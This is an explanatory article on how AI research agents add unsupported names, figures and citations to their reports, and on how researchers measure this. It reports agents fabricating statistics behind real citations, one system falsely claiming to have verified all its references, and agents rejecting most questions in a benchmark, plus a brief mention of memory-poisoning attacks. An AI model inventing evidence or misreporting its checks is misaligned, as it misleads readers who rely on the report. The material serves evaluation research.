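# Unsupported detail in reports by AI research agents, and how it is measured

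## Research agents and the kinds of unsupported detail in their reports

A research agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop to answer a question at length. It breaks the question into parts, searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer these agents, usually under the name "deep research", and people use them for market analyses, policy briefs and literature reviews.

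These reports sometimes contain unsupported details, such as names, dates, figures or background that nothing the agent read supports. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", a word that also covers false statements. Whether a detail is supported doesn't determine whether it is true, so anyone measuring unsupported detail first has to decide what to check claims against.

### The loop and the trace

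The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into four parts. Query planning splits the question into smaller ones. Information acquisition sends these to a search engine or another tool and filters the results. Memory management stores, updates and prunes the findings so that the model can keep working over a long search. Answer generation uses the remaining findings to write a report with citations. The cycle repeats because a page found in one round can raise a question for the next. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), by contrast, a fixed program fetches passages from an index and the model answers from them.

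*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent's work more simply, as rounds of planning, searching and summarising, with the report as the last summary. Each round therefore ends with text the model wrote, and later rounds build on that text as well as on the pages the agent found.

Many systems also split the work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems and found the same roles in each. A searcher condenses the retrieved pages into snippets and summaries, a researcher writes notes from the searcher's output, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Nvidia's AI-Q also has a separate planner for the outline, while MS-Agent's orchestrator writes the plan before any web search. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic says its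 Research feature uses parallel subagents that explore different aspects of a question and condense what they find for a lead agent. The model that writes the final sentence may therefore never have read the page it cites. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because both the content and the citations can change as they pass between agents.

A trace is the record of an agent's run. The harness, the program that runs the model and decides which tools and text it gets, can save the searches, retrieved pages, tool outputs and notes passed between agents. A good trace lets a checker see what the agent saw. Checkers can't reliably get this from the live web, because pages change and paywalls block some readers. Hirsch and colleagues therefore took their source documents from the trace. They also compared the URLs in the reports with those in the trace, which exposed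 links that the model had made up.

Commercial agents provide less complete records. According to OpenAI's *websocket events* reference, a developer using its interface can request the sources of a web search, the results of a file search and the outputs of code, but the model's reasoning is encrypted. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the traces of five commercial agents from the web pages that display their work, and they describe the result as a proxy for the real process. Grok's page did not show the planning steps. When records are incomplete, a claim that seems unsupported may have come from a web page that the interface did not display.

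### From a thin fact to a full sentence

Suppose an agent is writing about public services in the invented town of Harwick, and the only relevant line it has retrieved is "Harwick opened a new library in 2019." The agent writes, "In March 2019 Harwick opened a £4 million library, designed by a local firm, to replace a cramped Victorian building."

The new sentence is plausible and looks better researched than the old one. To check it, a reader has to split it into separate claims and check each one. The retrieved line supports the claim that Harwick opened a new library in 2019. It does not support the six other claims, which are the month, the price, the local designer, the older building, its age and its cramped rooms. A link to the page at the end of the sentence would make it look as if the page supports all seven.

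Real cases are similar. In TrajectoryKit, a system built on a small open model, Hirsch and colleagues repeatedly saw the orchestrator invent a precise statistic and cite a real source that did not contain it.

### How a claim can stand to the evidence

Whether a claim has support depends on the evidence set, the text that someone checks it against. That text might be a single known document, the cited pages, the whole trace or the open web. For a claim with a citation, checked against the trace, there are four basic possibilities:

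- The cited page supports it. The line about Harwick supports the year 2019.
- The evidence contradicts it. A report that put the opening in 2018 would be in this position.
- The evidence neither supports it nor rules it out. This is the case with the £4 million.
- The cited page does not support it, but another retrieved page does. The agent might have found the price in a newspaper article and then linked to the council's home page.

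Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put the first three in logical notation. Let *D* be the source document and *s* a sentence about it. The document supports the sentence if *D* ⊨ *s*, meaning that *s* must be true whenever *D* is. The sentence contradicts the document if *D* ⊨ ¬*s*, and the matter is absent if neither holds. Their scheme assumes a consistent document, and they removed inconsistent ones. An agent's trace may be inconsistent, since it contains dozens of pages and one may support a claim that another contradicts.

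The fourth possibility requires a second check of the evidence. Zhan and colleagues first check a claim against the pages it cites. If those pages do not support it, they search everything the agent retrieved. A claim supported there is a misattribution, and one with no support in any of that material is a fabrication, which here does not imply intent to deceive. TrajectoryKit's invented statistics are fabrications in this sense, even though the links beside them are real. A new link can fix a misattribution, but a fabrication needs either fresh research or deletion. Citation accuracy, the share of cited claims that their cited pages support, does not distinguish the two. A procedure that checks only for support also cannot distinguish claims the sources contradict from claims they do not mention.

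Research on summarisation, where the source is one fixed document, has an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked people to mark every unsupported passage in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They called an error intrinsic if the summary misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that wasn't there. For example, one article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and one system's summary called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error. Another system gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is an extrinsic error.

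Later papers simplified the definitions. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) defines intrinsic errors as those that contradict the document, and extrinsic errors as additions that can't be verified from the document alone. These definitions are easier to apply, but they change how some errors are classified. Maynez and colleagues objected to "former London mayor" because the article did not confirm it, though the article did not rule it out either. They classified errors by where the material came from, whereas the later definitions depend on whether the document contradicts it. The embellishments in the Harwick sentence are extrinsic under both.

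### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim is grounded if the evidence the agent had supports it, whether or not the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) tests for grounding by putting "According to *P*" in front of the sentence, where *P* is the source, and asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. The test does not check whether *P* is right. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2025) also distinguishes accuracy with respect to a given document from accuracy about the world, and measures only the first.

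In *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, the librarian and blogger Aaron Tay (2025) distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether its source supports it. His example is a passage about the Eiffel Tower that gives its completion date and height but not its location. If the passage misprinted the height as 530 metres instead of 330, claims about the tower could be true or false and, in either case, supported or unsupported by the passage.

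| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "The tower was completed in 1889." The date is in the passage. | "The tower is 530 metres tall." The agent copied the misprint. |
| Not grounded | "The tower is in Paris." The location is not in the passage. | "The tower is in Lyon." The passage gives no location, and this one is wrong. |

People disagree most about claims that are true but not supported by the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they improve a summary, because good writers draw on what they know, as when a sports reporter who understands the game adds colour that the match record lacks. In their study, 73.1% of the summaries written by journalists contained material that was not in the article. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that correct additions could improve a summary. *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection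 of annotated model answers, is stricter. Its annotators marked a police officer's name as a hallucination if the source did not contain it, even where the name might be right.

For a research report, the stricter standard is better because readers can't trace an ungrounded claim to its source. A reader who doubts the £4 million follows the link and finds no price. The agent may have seen the figure on another page, drawn it from its training data, or made it up, and the reader can't tell which. The reader also can't judge how reliable the figure is, since a price from audited accounts deserves more trust than one from a rumour. Anyone who wants to rely on the figure has to do the research again.

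Readers also cannot tell a true addition from a false one by the text alone, and better models have not changed this. Over 90% of the extrinsic additions that Maynez and colleagues checked were wrong, but their models date from 2020 and were far weaker than today's, so the rate is no guide to current agents.

A grounded error, meaning one that comes from the source, is easier to accept. Tay reports that Undermind, an academic search tool, gave a user a paper whose abstract contained false statements. The user did not mind, because a reader could find the error by checking the source.

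Evidence that a checker finds outside a report's citations can show that a claim is true, but not that the agent had any grounds for it. The checker in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, opens a report's citations first and searches further if it needs to, so it may rely on such evidence.

### What does not count, and where people disagree

A report that only repeated its sources would be of little use. A checker should therefore not count sound inference, arithmetic on retrieved figures, opinion marked as opinion, or common knowledge as unsupported detail, though borderline cases of all four are disputed.

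Inference is in principle the least controversial kind of unsupported detail. Maynez and colleagues don't count a detail as an error if a reader can infer it from the document. Ding and colleagues also accept such details, but label them separately. In one of their examples, an article mentions that the 2007 athletics championships were also awarded without bidding, and a summary concludes that this was "not the first time". Those words are not in the article, but the conclusion follows from it.

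Deciding how closely a claim must follow from its source is difficult. Tay gave several tools an abstract about gender-related concepts in search results, and most of them concluded that the search method favoured papers with male co-authors, which is a different matter. Google's NotebookLM avoided that mistake but was too strict in another case. When Tay gave it the date on which Lee Kuan Yew became prime minister of Singapore, it would not conclude that Lee had been born by then. A workable test is whether the source could be true and the claim false. Applied strictly, that test would rule out much of the interpretation that people want from a research report, and Shi and colleagues list the boundary between novelty and hallucination among the field's open problems.

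A figure calculated correctly from retrieved numbers can still depend on unstated assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of three running times, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but to accept the claim a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Similarly, an agent that divided the cost of a library in 2019 by a town's population in 2023 would produce a precise cost per head from two retrieved numbers that should not be combined.

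Opinions need no source. Jacovi and colleagues used models as judges to decide whether a document supports a response, and the prompts they wrote for these judges exempt opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. The exemption should cover only the judgement in an opinion, not the facts it assumes. "Harwick was wise to borrow the money" expresses an opinion about the borrowing, but it also includes the factual claim that the town borrowed the money, which needs support.

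Common knowledge is the most disputed kind of unsupported detail. In one of their prompts, Jacovi and colleagues tell the judge not to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", an exception that would probably cover an unsourced statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Less famous facts are harder to judge. Ding and colleagues cite an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus wears a green jacket, and a summary in which he wins the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf knows that the winner gets the jacket, but to other readers the summary seems to have added a fact. Tay expects the problem to be worse in academic work, where specialists find things obvious that outsiders would want a source for.

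Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category, for claims that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they labelled fell into this category, and roughly 15% were fabricated or contradicted the source. Counting the sentences in the separate category as errors would therefore raise the reported error rate from about 15% to about 24%. In *RAGTruth*, annotators count additions that may be true as hallucinations but tag them "implicit_true", so that users of the data can decide whether to include them.

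Another approach is to exclude the hard cases. Jacovi and colleagues told their prompt writers to avoid expert knowledge and mathematical or logical reasoning, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses the same prompts with newer judges. This makes the verdicts clearer but leaves out much of what a research agent does. The typical embellishment is easier to judge. People may disagree about whether a fact about green jackets is common knowledge, but the price of Harwick's library is not common knowledge by any definition.

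## Why agents add detail they did not find

A language model writes by choosing likely next words, and a sentence about a new library is likely to include its cost. This explains how a model can produce the £4 million figure in the Harwick example without having read it, but not why models add such details more often in some reports than in others. Researchers have looked for reasons in the length of the text, gaps in the evidence, earlier mistakes and the way developers grade models. The evidence is strongest on length and on the final writing step, because researchers tested these by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

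### Length and the supply of facts

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model working without search, for biographies of 183 people, varying only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. They split each biography into single facts and checked these against Wikipedia and, where that failed, Google results. The share of facts that these sources supported fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

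The number of errors grows faster than the length of the biography. If the number of facts rises in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one. Since 9.5% of those facts are wrong instead of 5.5%, the longer biography has between eight and nine times as many errors.

These figures are closer to a measure of truth than of grounding, since the model had retrieved nothing that could support its claims. They also come from an old model and do not indicate current error rates. The experiment remains useful mainly because it tested three explanations for the decline.

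One explanation is error propagation, in which a mistake leads to further mistakes later in the text. Zhao and colleagues went through each biography in order, marking a supported fact 0 and an unsupported one 1. They then calculated how strongly each mark was related to the mark *k* facts later:

*r*ₖ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the mark on fact *t* and *x̄* is the average mark. A value near zero means an error in one fact does not help predict an error *k* facts later. The value was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart, so errors clustered slightly and did not build up.

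In a second test of whether errors propagate, the researchers put an error into the first sentence and let the model continue. For the actor Harrison Ford, they changed the date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.08% to 82.95%, as intended. In the second sentence it fell only from 92.01% to 91.50%, and across all the sentences after the first it rose slightly, from 90.79% to 91.17%. A wrong date of birth is a weak test, though, because little else in an actor's biography depends on it.

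Another explanation is that a model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two parts and measured only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. When they lengthened a first part on early life from 100 words to about 400, precision in the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first part covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly. A few hundred extra words therefore had little effect, but research agents work with far more text than that.

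Zhao and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable facts first, then fills the remaining space with less reliable details. To test this, they kept each response at about 400 words and varied the number of topics it covered. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when responses gave 200 words to each of two topics than when they gave all 400 to one. For early life and personal life, precision was 85.35% when a response covered both topics and 82.49% when it covered only one. Because the total length was the same, the difference must come from the number of words per topic.

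Their biographies of the actor Doug Sheehan give an example of the extra text. When given 200 words for his early life, the model wrote that Sheehan grew up in Southern California. When given 400, it described the region's "vibrant and culturally rich environment" and added that he encountered the entertainment industry at a young age.

Another of their examples fits the explanation less well. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, the model wrongly gave 2009 as the year he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, although its 100-word version had dated the start of his term to February 2010. The model had therefore not run out of facts about the appointment. Facts exhaustion is also an inference from the model's output, since Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly examine what the model knew.

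A research agent can search for more facts when it runs short, so a length requirement alone should be less likely to make it add unsupported detail. The risk should rise again when its searches find little. An agent that has found one line about Harwick's library and must write a 300-word section on it is in much the same position as GPT-4o writing about an actor's childhood.

### Gaps in the evidence

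Agents often plan a report's structure before they search for evidence, as MS-Agent does. Suppose the plan calls for a table of new libraries with the opening date, cost and architect of each. The agent finds the opening date of Harwick's library, but the council's page on its cost fails to load. A careful writer would search again or leave the cell empty. A language model that has just written costs for four other towns is most likely to continue with a fifth, and its training data contains many library costs to draw on.

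In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in full traces. They use the term synthesis hallucination for cases where the evidence is incomplete and the model writes weakly supported content, often because the task demands a structure that the evidence cannot fill. They ran two agent frameworks on 100 research tasks each and used GPT-5 as the judge. The judge found synthesis hallucination in 25 runs of Open Deep Research, which used GPT-5, and in 80 runs of Step Deep Research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. The two setups differed in both framework and model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of one from the other. The counts are of whole runs, so a report with one weakly supported passage counts the same as a report with many.

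In one run, the user wanted evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year has a measurable effect on the surrounding region. The agent could not open many of the studies it cited but still gave exact figures for them, including 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages from a study of Dane County. It also used internal placeholders as citations. The judge concluded that the agent had filled a complex structure with "unverified or invented data".

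An agent that cites a study without reading it has not necessarily invented the figure it reports. Search engines return short extracts with their links, and an agent can copy a correct figure from an extract without opening the page. The trace would then support the figure. Extracts in this run did contain such figures. One gave $295 million as the direct spending linked to Rapid City's airport, while the report gave $153 million.

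A larger study suggests that invented content is research agents' most common failure. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, which the team and human experts reduced to 14. The six largest account for about three quarters of the failures.

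| Type of failure | Stage where it appears | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | Writing | 18.95% |
| Too little outside information | Retrieval | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | Reasoning | 11.09% |
| Content that departs from the request | Writing | 10.73% |
| Misunderstood requirements | Reasoning | 10.55% |
| Failure to verify | Retrieval | 8.72% |
| Eight other types | All three | 23.66% |

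These are shares of failures, so they do not mean that 19% of the claims in the reports were fabricated. They also do not show the stage at which a failure began. If a search fails and the model invents a price, the invention appears at the writing stage, although better retrieval might have prevented it. The OPPO team found that poor retrieval and fabrication tended to occur together. Models inventing details to fill gaps left by poor retrieval would produce that pattern, but so would hard topics that cause both problems.

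The team calls its largest category "strategic content fabrication" and describes agents as trying to create an illusion of rigour. Its counts cannot show a motive, because a model that only continues a text in the most likely way would produce the same reports.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* reports that when a system could not access a database it had planned to analyse, it filled the blank sections anyway. One system stated that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although such data is not public. Another listed 24 references and claimed to have verified them all, but several of the links were dead.

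Detailed requirements for a report may also lead agents to fill gaps with unsupported detail. To create the FINDER benchmark used in this study, experts took the short questions of an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, and added requirements about length, scope and format. For most systems, citation accuracy was lower on FINDER. More requirements create more places where evidence can be missing, but the longer prompts were also harder in other ways, so gap-filling is only one possible reason for the drop.

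Some developers tell agents not to add detail they did not find. The instructions in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) include "Do not use common sense to 'fill in' unknown specific data". This rule shows that developers expect models to fill gaps, but it is not evidence that the instruction works.

Sometimes the agent has already found the evidence it needs but doesn't use it. Zhan and colleagues studied this with DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks selected because agents tended to hallucinate on them. Agents relied heavily on what they found early in a run and used fewer passages from later searches, even when the later results were more relevant. If the price of Harwick's library turns up in the last round of searches, the agent may leave it out of the report and guess a figure, even though the price is in the trace.

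Zhan and colleagues also argue that agents prefer information that many pages repeat. They grouped retrieved passages with similar content and compared the most relevant groups. Agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. Part of this gap probably arises because a group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, and large groups contain more passages.

### Whether one error leads to another

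Zhao and colleagues found very little error propagation within a biography, whereas Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in agents' traces. Zhan's team linked an earlier error to a later one if the first logically implied the second, or if the agent had planned an action based on the first. They then divided each run into three equal stages. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, over 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first stage. Salesforce's open-source agent had fewer of these errors early on, and over 40% of its errors came in the last stage.

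Both findings can be true, partly because the 57% is a share of only the errors that had successors, and most errors may have none. Zhan and colleagues call propagation "relatively rare overall" and report that fewer than 2% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucination in any system they could measure. They describe the links between errors as potential dependencies, so some linked errors may have arisen independently.

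Errors also have more opportunity to spread in an agent's work than in an account of Harrison Ford's career, where little depends on his birthday. Suppose an agent wrongly notes in its first round that Harwick's library cost £4 million. In the next round it may search for a £4 million loan that paid for the library, and in the final report it may divide the £4 million by the town's population. Even copying the price from its notes into the report can count as a linked error.

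The concentration in the first stage is less striking than it seems, because an early error has more time to lead to later ones. If errors occurred at random throughout a run and any two were equally likely to be linked, the earlier error in a linked pair would fall in the first third of the run with a probability of 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. Real errors are probably not so evenly spread, but a share of 57% would not be surprising even if early errors were no more harmful than late ones.

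Yu and colleagues suggest that one fault can also trigger another in Step Deep Research, where neglected contradictions often appear alongside synthesis hallucination. Their counts do not support this, because 18 of the 23 runs with neglected contradictions (78%) also had synthesis hallucination, about the same as the 80% for all runs. In Open Deep Research, nine of the ten runs with neglected contradictions also had synthesis hallucination, compared with 25% of all runs. But ten runs are very few, and a topic with poor sources could cause both faults.

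Better evidence would come from putting an error into an agent's notes and watching what happens, as Zhao and colleagues did with biographies. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, finds such direct evidence in only one setting, an attack that plants false material in a model's memory. That evidence does not show how often models reuse their own ordinary errors.

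### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the tests developers use reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average by guessing, so it should guess rather than admit it doesn't know whenever *p* is above zero.

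They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess is then worth, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score from guessing is above zero only if *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, so it scores better by answering "I don't know".

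The argument also applies to research reports, which graders often score with a rubric, a list of things that a good report should contain. If the rubric asks for the cost of the library and the grader does not check the source, an agent earns a point for inventing a price but not for admitting that it found none. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, found that strong research systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed stable. A developer who relied on those scores would have no reason to correct either fault.

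Good presentation is a poor guide to accuracy. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) tested agents that write scientific papers. Anthropic's Claude Code scored higher for presentation than OpenAI's Codex, but its papers contained more than ten major contradictions each, even with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with about three for Codex with GPT-5.4. A grader who looked only at presentation would have preferred the less accurate agent, though two products are not enough to establish a general trade-off between presentation and accuracy.

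The best objection to Kalai and colleagues is that their arithmetic, though correct, may explain only some of the unsupported detail in reports. Their penalty applies to wrong answers, and an unsupported detail may be right. If a model correctly remembers a price from its training data and is 99% sure of it, the price passes any reasonable confidence threshold and enters the report without support. Penalties for wrong answers would therefore discourage false additions but not true ones. To discourage both, a grader has to compare the report with the evidence the agent had.

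Unlike an exam candidate, a report writer can also leave a detail out without comment. Nobody asked for the month Harwick's library opened, and the sentence would have been complete without it. Rewards for guessing on tests do not directly explain such a detail, but they could if the habit of guessing carries over to reports, or if graders prefer text that looks specific.

Rewarding caution also has drawbacks. Half of DeepHalluBench's 50 short-answer questions have no answer, and an agent gets credit for recognising this. The agents from Salesforce and Qwen had the highest overall scores because they rejected 80% and 72% of the unanswerable questions, but they answered none of the answerable ones correctly. Gemini did not correctly reject any of the unanswerable questions. Kalai and colleagues' scheme encourages blanket refusal less, since "I don't know" always earns zero, but it works well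 only if a model can judge how likely it is to be right.

The effects of training vary between models. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* compares 12 pairs of models on two sets of factual questions. All four pairs in which the model learned first from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning improved on both sets. The three pairs that used reinforcement learning alone declined on one set, TriviaQA. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

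Developers can reduce the penalty for honesty by asking for it separately from the report. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has experimented with "confessions", follow-up notes in which a model admits that it made something up or was unsure. A developer can reward candour in the note without changing the report's grade, but readers benefit only if they receive the note with the report.

### Changing only the writer

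An experiment by Wu provides the most direct evidence about where unsupported detail enters a report. One of its two tools, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and checks them against the retrieved evidence. It counts hallucinated claims, misattributed claims, and necessary facts that the report leaves out. The other, ClaimWriter, replaces the part of a research system that writes the report. It extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline that follows the user's question, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources.

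Wu put ClaimWriter into three existing research systems and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. Because the systems' searching had not improved, much of their unsupported detail must have been avoidable with the evidence they had already collected. Recall of necessary facts also rose, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, so the drop in hallucination did not come simply from leaving things out.

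The result fits the idea of gap-filling. A model that writes from an outline and notes can easily cover a gap with a plausible sentence, whereas a list of sourced claims gives it specific material for each section and makes any shortage easier to notice. However, the extraction of facts, the outline and the links to sources in ClaimWriter could each account for part of the improvement, and it is unclear from the overall reduction which matters most.

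Some of the improvement may come from fixing errors that arose before the writing began. ClaimWriter extracts facts from the sources, so it may bypass other agents' summaries and any details invented in them. Giving the old writer the same extracted facts would help show how much unsupported detail comes from bad notes and how much from bad writing. An independent audit would also be useful, because Wu designed both ClaimWriter and the tool used to evaluate it, and both treat a report as a collection of claims tied to sources.

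In a similar experiment in medicine, the rate of factual contradictions depended heavily on the model that combined the agents' answers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) studies systems in which several agents propose answers and an aggregator combines them. The researchers made GPT-5.4-mini the aggregator in a system that had used a small Llama model, and kept the proposals the same. Factual contradictions fell from 0.148 to 0.044 per claim, almost the same as GPT-5.4-mini's rate of 0.042 when it worked alone.

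A strong aggregator could thus make up for weak proposals. The system also performed at about GPT-5.4-mini's own level when GPT-5.4-mini was the proposer and a weaker model was the aggregator. Hallucination was high only when both models were weak. The last step is therefore a good place to remove errors, though they may have started earlier. Scaling up the collaboration made almost no difference, because agents can't get a fact from each other if none of them has it.

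## Choosing the test tasks and the evidence to check against

Measuring unsupported detail requires a task for the agent and a set of evidence to check its report against. These choices can change which agent scores best, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows what they were. Ordinary research questions are often poor tests. If the web covers the topic well, the agent has few gaps to fill, and if nobody knows what the agent could have found, it is hard to tell an invented detail from an obscure real one. Researchers therefore often design tasks in which they control the evidence.

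### Tasks that bring out added detail

The simplest test task is to give the agent a source with little detail and ask for a longer text. A researcher might supply the line "Harwick opened a new library in 2019", switch off web access and ask for 150 words. Only the facts in that line are supported, so a checker can spot additions without searching. This separates the agent's tendency to add detail from its skill at finding pages.

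The task also puts the agent under unusual pressure, because nobody can write 150 informative words from a seven-word source. The resulting rate therefore measures how often the agent embellishes under that pressure, not in ordinary work. Repeating the task but letting the agent write less would show how much of the invention comes from the length requirement.

Real subjects cause a further problem, since a model asked to expand a short note on the Eiffel Tower can add correct facts from its training data. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects reasoning about documents, replaces the real people, places and organisations in its documents with invented ones. The model that invents the names must avoid real names, ordinary surnames and small changes to famous names, since a near match could lead a model to recall the original. *Dr-CiK* (2026), which tests research agents on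 forecasting, gives its entities synthetic profiles for the same reason. Rewriting documents can accidentally remove evidence, so *Dr-CiK* also checks whether a model that isn't shown the key values can reconstruct them from the finished documents alone.

Another design removes a fact and leaves everything else in place. In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a research assistant that answers questions from a laboratory's own collection of papers. They asked it 50 questions that each depended on a single paper, once with the full collection and once without the 49 papers that held the answers. They repeated this with three models, which gave 79 correct answers in total when the papers were present. With the papers removed, the system declined to answer in 68 of those 79 cases, answered wrongly in four and answered correctly in five. The scoring program left the other two unclassified.

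The question, model and tools are the same in both runs, so apart from chance, the difference between them comes from the missing evidence. The five correct answers are harder to interpret because the model may have remembered the fact or found it in another paper, and only the trace could show which.

The test fails if the agent can still find the removed fact. Fischer and colleagues switched off web access because the agent could have found the missing papers online. They also discovered that their removal procedure had not covered a newly added index of text passages, which invalidated the earlier version of the test. They now confirm before every run that all 49 papers are in the full collection and that none are in the reduced one.

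An agent that does well on this test may still add unsupported details to a report. The test question specifies the fact the agent needs, whereas nobody asked for the price of Harwick's library. Removing a whole paper also leaves a more obvious gap than a report writer usually faces. Fischer and colleagues contrast their approach with RefusalBench, which keeps the document but damages its text, for example by deleting the key fact. This is closer to the usual case, where the agent has a relevant page that lacks one detail.

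A third option is to ask about something that doesn't exist. *HalluLens* (2025) creates names by mixing parts of real animal, plant and medicine names, and has language models make up businesses, events and products. It then asks the model being tested about them, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." The animal doesn't exist, so any information in the answer counts as a hallucination. Scoring takes little work because the checker only needs to confirm that the name is unused.

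This rule can be too strict. *Lusitanica* is Latin for Portuguese, so it is reasonable to infer that the animal probably lives in Portugal, but the rule counts that answer as a hallucination. The larger weakness is that recognising a fake subject is a different skill from writing carefully about a real one with few sources, so an agent could refuse to describe *Penapis lusitanica* and still invent an architect for Harwick's library.

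Fischer and colleagues ran a version of this test with 100 papers that do not exist. They identified 80 by made-up DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to papers, and described the other 20 by title and claim. One Qwen model refused 98 of the requests and another refused all 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 72 and stopped without writing an answer in another 20. None of the models cited a paper from the local collection as if it were the invented one. That last count covers only citations, so it would not include any invented findings described in prose.

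In the remaining design, researchers request the same topic at several lengths, as Zhao and colleagues did with biographies. This isolates the effect of length for a model that works from memory, but a research agent may also search more when asked for 2,000 words than when asked for 500. To test the writing alone, researchers would have to save the evidence from one run and have the agent write every version from it.

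Longer texts also tend to include more obscure facts, which a narrow evidence set is less likely to contain. If a checker relies on one encyclopedia page, measured accuracy could therefore fall with length even if every statement were true.

### Four evidence sets

A claim can pass against one evidence set and fail against another, because each answers a different question.

| Evidence set | Question it answers | What it misses | Cost |
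|---|---|---|---|
| Known source | Did the writer add anything to the document it was given? | Errors in the document, and anything about how well the agent searches | Low. The checker reads one text, though someone has to prepare it. |
| Trace | Did the agent have evidence for the claim? | Errors copied from sources, and support that the log failed to record | Moderate to high. The harness must save everything, and the checker may have to search dozens of pages. |
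| Cited pages | Can a reader confirm the claim by following its citation? | Claims without citations, and support on other pages the agent read | Moderate. There are few pages per claim, but some no longer open. |
| Open web | Is the claim true, as far as public sources show? | Whether the agent had any grounds for it, and facts that nobody has put online | High. Each doubtful claim needs new searches. |

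*Lost in the Maze* (2025), a study of agents that search over many rounds, uses the trace as evidence. Its checker splits the agent's explanation into claims and looks for support in all the tool responses from the search. Statements without citations have no cited page to check against, so *ReportBench* (2025) uses two web-connected Gemini models to check them against the open web.

A trace is useful only if it is complete. Fischer and colleagues compared two ways for a model to use a collection of papers. It either received five documents chosen by a search program or searched and read for itself. In three runs covering two models, the share of supported claims appeared to be no higher when the model did its own reading. But the trace had left out passages returned by some of the reading tools, so the judge treated claims based on them as unsupported. Every run had the same gap, so repeating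 the experiment had not exposed the mistake. With a complete trace, the judge found support for 54% to 63% of claims when the two models did their own reading, compared with 28% to 29% when they received fixed documents.

### Frozen collections and saved pages

Researchers can avoid many problems with the live web by giving every agent the same frozen collection of documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find online. The original set contained only questions and answers, so they first had to find the evidence.

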